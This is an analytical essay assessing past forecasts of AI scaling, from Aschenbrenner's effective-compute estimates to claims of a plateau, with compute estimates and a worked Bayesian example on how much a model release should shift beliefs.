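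The reasoning held up well through GPT-4 but needed amending after that. Branwen borrowed an image from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which learning from raw data is the cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. But between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved, and most of the improvement seems to have come from reinforcement learning. Branwen did expect better designs to make models more powerful, but the essay gave no way of predicting which abilities would appear, or when, and that vagueness made the forecast easier to fulfil.

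### Counting orders of magnitude

In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a much more specific forecast in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He argued that by the end of 2027 models would improve as much again as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that they could then plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He treats that as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term others define differently.

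The method is to add up orders of magnitude of effective compute.

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Forecast from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" (no number given) | From base model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

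Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute and efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year over the long run. Over four years, that adds two orders of magnitude for each, or four in total. The best guess of five therefore requires additional growth, such as from a training cluster costing more than $100 billion, which Aschenbrenner considered plausible but less certain than one costing tens of billions.

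"Unhobbling" is anything that lets a model make better use of what it has already learned, including post-training, tools and longer reasoning. Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens of reasoning coherently, equivalent to a few minutes' thought for a person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute. With millions of tokens, a model could do the equivalent of several months' work. A 2021 study of the board game Hex found that 1.2 orders of magnitude more test-time compute could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If the same ratio held for language models, four more orders of magnitude of test-time compute could replace about three of training compute.

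So far the conclusion has held up well. By METR's estimates, the time horizon grew about 90- to 135-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, depending on which GPT-4 figure we use. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is at least 180 times GPT-4's. On this measure, the jump since GPT-4 was already larger than the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, more than a year and a half before the forecast's deadline. The other benchmark forecast has also held up. Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% on the GPQA science questions, and experts in the field about 80%, when Aschenbrenner predicted that models would master the test within a generation or two. By February 2025, OpenAI was reporting 79.7% for o3-mini.

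It is too early to judge the forecast that models will be able to do an AI researcher's whole job by the end of 2027. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research considerably, which is much closer to the forecast than most sceptics expected in 2024.

The arithmetic behind the conclusion has been less accurate. GPT-4.5 used about one order of magnitude more training compute than GPT-4, and GPT-5 used about half an order of magnitude more. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 0.7 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4. Mythos may have used about 1.8 more, if the outside calculation of its compute is right, so the largest runs could still reach the forecast two orders of magnitude by the deadline. But the models that produced most of the gains up to 2025 used far less compute than the trend implied.

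Unhobbling made up the difference. Aschenbrenner suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their own errors, and OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. This was the essay's best prediction, and it did not come from extrapolating a trend. Unhobbling is also the only row in the table without a number, so almost any total could be made to fit afterwards by crediting it with more or less. The forecast's success is therefore better evidence that Aschenbrenner understood what was limiting models than that counting orders of magnitude is a reliable method.

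### Three claims about a plateau

The claim that AI was hitting a wall could mean at least three things: that pretraining loss would stop falling, that extra compute would add less capability, or that scaling alone would never produce general intelligence. Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence on them differs a great deal.

#### Loss will stop falling

The strongest argument for this claim is that text is limited. Aschenbrenner took it seriously and wrote that there was "a very real chance things stall out". Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, while simple deduplication cut Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, from more than 100 trillion tokens to 30 trillion. Public code came to only a few trillion tokens, and training on the same text repeatedly helps only for a while.

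Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that there was still plenty of data. By December 2024, he thought that "pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end", a line that Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* uses as a heading. In policy research, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", and that laws that used the scale of pretraining to decide which models to regulate could become less effective.

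This claim proved wrong for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose loss fell steeply in 2026. The sceptics did have some evidence, since OpenAI's loss was almost flat from 2023 to late 2025. But the flat curve was weak evidence of a limit, because OpenAI mostly released smaller models in those years, and the one clear exception, GPT-4.5, had a clearly lower loss.

Sutskever's wording is also consistent with this outcome. If developers overcame the shortage of text with synthetic data or better methods, pretraining as people knew it in 2024 may have ended even though the loss kept falling. Neither company has said enough about its methods for outsiders to tell whether this happened.

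#### Extra compute will buy less capability

*larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a LessWrong essay written before GPT-4, made a purer version of this claim. It accepted that loss would keep falling and that people would make wonderful things with larger models, but predicted that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and little would come of it.

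This forecast turned out badly wrong. Mathematics is among the areas where models have improved most, and OpenAI reports transformative abilities there since its loss fell below 0.8. The essay's defenders could reply that it was about larger GPT-style models, and that reinforcement learning produced much of the improvement. That is a fair point about o1 and o3, but it is less convincing for GPT-4, which could already reason productively step by step before OpenAI trained models specifically to do so.

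The press reports of late 2024 made a narrower claim and had better evidence for it. As Understanding AI recounts, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. All three companies had recently released impressive small and medium-sized models, but none had released a large model that was dramatically better.

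The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed this account, saying that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as it should and that Anthropic had kept it private to generate training data and score Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers during training. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it had little reason to sell a large model if a smaller one could learn most of its abilities. Understanding AI replied that both explanations could be true. OpenAI had just begun to charge $200 a month for its best version of o1, so customers would pay for a much better model if a company had one.

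The loss figures from December 2026 slightly support SemiAnalysis's account. Claude 3.6 Sonnet improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no change in pretraining loss, so the improvement seems to have come after pretraining, when data and scores from a larger model could have helped. The figures don't show how good that larger model was.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, and the report about it was broadly accurate. But on a logarithmic scale, the increase in training compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was only a little over half as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the improvement should have been smaller even if compute was as useful as ever. Many readers took the comparison as evidence that scaling had reached a limit, without adjusting for the smaller increase in compute.

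Overall progress did not stall either. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best model had reached 174 by late 2026, 24 points above GPT-5, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. Mertens and colleagues found hints that each tenfold increase in compute now brings a smaller gain, but the index scores don't settle whether it does.

#### Scaling alone will not reach general intelligence

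The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since 2022 that larger language models would not lead to AGI and that researchers would need new architectures. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he says events have proved him right. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had bet that researchers could find a new architecture that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer had improved on LSTMs.

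Altman's remark gives Marcus less support than the title suggests. Someone can expect a large improvement from a new architecture without thinking that AI will stop advancing if nobody finds one. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching from LSTMs to transformers had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 350 at 2023 scale, and any developer would want another gain of that size.

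A better argument for the claim is that people learn from far less experience than AI systems do. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out that a teenager in Florida can qualify for a driving licence after 50 hours of supervised practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles and still make strange mistakes. LeCun, who left Meta to work on a different approach, wants systems that learn how the world works from sights and sounds as well as words, and that can predict the results of their own actions. But the article found little hard evidence that scaling was about to stop working.

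In late 2025, Sutskever made a similar point about the field as a whole. He said 2020 to 2025 had been the age of scaling, and that it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His emphasis on research has proved sound so far, since Anthropic credits much of its recent progress to better algorithms. His suggestion that the age of scaling had ended is more doubtful. OpenAI credits the fall in its loss mainly to investment in both research and compute, so scaling seems to have continued alongside the research.

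No developer has tested Marcus's claim that scaling alone won't produce AGI, because all of them have added new methods as they scaled. If a company does build AGI, its training will almost certainly include methods that GPT-3's did not, so Marcus could still say that scaling alone didn't do it. The claim may well be correct, but investors and policymakers can learn very little from it about how capable the next model will be. Marcus also uses it to argue that spending trillions on data centres makes no sense. That conclusion depends on a separate claim, that extra compute adds too little capability to be worth the price.

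### Forecasts of training compute

Other forecasters tried to predict the compute itself. In 2024, one gave a 33% chance that electricity constraints would sharply slow growth in the number of training chips straight after GPT-5. GPT-4 had used perhaps 15,000 to 25,000 chips, each needing about 1 kilowatt including overheads, so the run drew up to 25 megawatts. If GPT-5 used 250,000 chips, it would need 250 megawatts, more than the largest data centres of the time. Another tenfold increase would take 2.5 gigawatts, the output of two or three nuclear reactors. If such a site took four years to build, the number of chips could grow only about 1.8-fold a year.

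Growth in training compute did slow for the best models, but this happened before GPT-5, largely because post-training had become a cheaper way to improve them. The largest training runs kept growing. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated the rate at about fivefold a year, but noted that the models trained with the most compute, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than their rivals. The forecaster was right to expect some kind of slowdown, but electricity doesn't seem to have been the main cause.

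Epoch AI predicted in the same article that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers had been increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, so Epoch AI expected total training compute to start growing quickly again. It said that shortages of good data and of reinforcement learning tasks, among other things, could prevent this.

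OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but nobody outside the company can yet say whether the prediction was right, because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size or training compute. The company could have used more compute than it did for GPT-4.5. A site with 400,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, roughly what OpenAI's partners planned for Abilene, Texas, in 2026, could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in six months at a third of its top speed. The web page *GPT-6* estimates that pretraining ran from about January to July. In that time, less than a tenth of such a site could have exceeded the highest estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute.

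The lower losses of OpenAI's 2026 models also fit the prediction. But Anthropic built some frontier models that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. The lowest estimate for GPT-4.5 is around 10²⁶ FLOP. So a leading model no longer needs a larger training run than GPT-4.5's, and Epoch AI's prediction seems likely to be right but is unconfirmed.

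The old pattern, in which each whole version number used 100 times the compute of the one before, did not return. Starting from GPT-4, that pattern would put GPT-6 at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 40 times what the whole Abilene site could do in those six months.

### How much should one release change a forecast?

Many people treated GPT-4 as strong evidence that progress would continue, then dismissed GPT-4.5 as a special case. Others treated GPT-4.5 as strong evidence that progress would slow, then gave little weight to the models that followed. Both groups were inconsistent, because anyone who would become more confident of fast progress after a strong release must become less confident after a weak one.

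How much a result changes a forecast depends on how likely the result was beforehand. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that fast progress will continue and a 40% chance that it is slowing. The forecaster puts the chance of a strong next release at 80% if fast progress continues and 40% if it is slowing.

| | Fast progress continues | Progress is slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the release | 60% | 40% |
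| Chance of a strong release | 80% | 40% |
| Belief after a strong release | 75% | 25% |
| Belief after a weak release | 33% | 67% |

The overall chance of a strong release is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 64%. Fast progress accounts for 48 of those 64 percentage points, so a strong release would raise the probability of fast progress from 60% to 75%. The chance of a weak release is 36%, and fast progress accounts for 12 of those 36 points, so a weak release would lower the probability to 33%.

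A strong release raises the forecaster's confidence by 15 points, while a weak one lowers it by about 27, because a weak release would be more of a surprise. Weighted by their probabilities, the changes cancel out (0.64 × 15 and 0.36 × 26.7 are both 9.6). If the forecaster instead goes up to 75% after a strong release but only down to 55% after a weak one, reasoning that any company can have an occasional weak release, the weighted average is about 68%. This forecaster expects, on average, to become more confident after the release, so either the starting figure of 60% was too low or one of the changes is wrong.

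The same release can justify different changes in confidence, depending on what people expected from it. Suppose two people were each 60% confident that fast progress was continuing before Orion was released as GPT-4.5. The first expected a GPT-5 with 100 times GPT-4's compute, and gave a modest result a 20% chance if fast progress was continuing and a 60% chance if it was slowing. GPT-4.5's modest result should have cut this person's confidence to 33%. The second knew that the model had only ten times the compute and no reasoning training, and put those chances at 60% and 80%. This person's confidence should have fallen only to 53%. The smaller drop is justified as long as the second person set those probabilities before the release.

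That person should then have taken the 2026 loss figures just as seriously. If a steep fall in loss had a 50% chance under fast progress and a 10% chance under a slowdown, seeing one would raise their confidence in fast progress from 53% to 85%. A sceptic who used OpenAI's flat losses as evidence of a wall has to accept a similar shift towards fast progress when losses fall steeply.

The test also shows why new models never seem to strengthen or weaken some claims. Someone who believes only that scaling alone won't produce AGI would expect strong and weak releases about as often as someone who disagrees, so neither kind of release should change either person's mind much.

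A company's failure to release an expected model can be evidence that the model disappointed. Suppose a company would release a very good large model 80% of the time and a disappointing one 30% of the time. If the two were equally likely at first, the fact that Claude 3.5 Opus never appeared would cut the chance that it was very good from 50% to 22%. But if SemiAnalysis was right that companies often keep good large models private to train smaller ones, the 80% might be only 50%, and the chance would fall only to 42%. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment tests is even weaker evidence of that model's capability.
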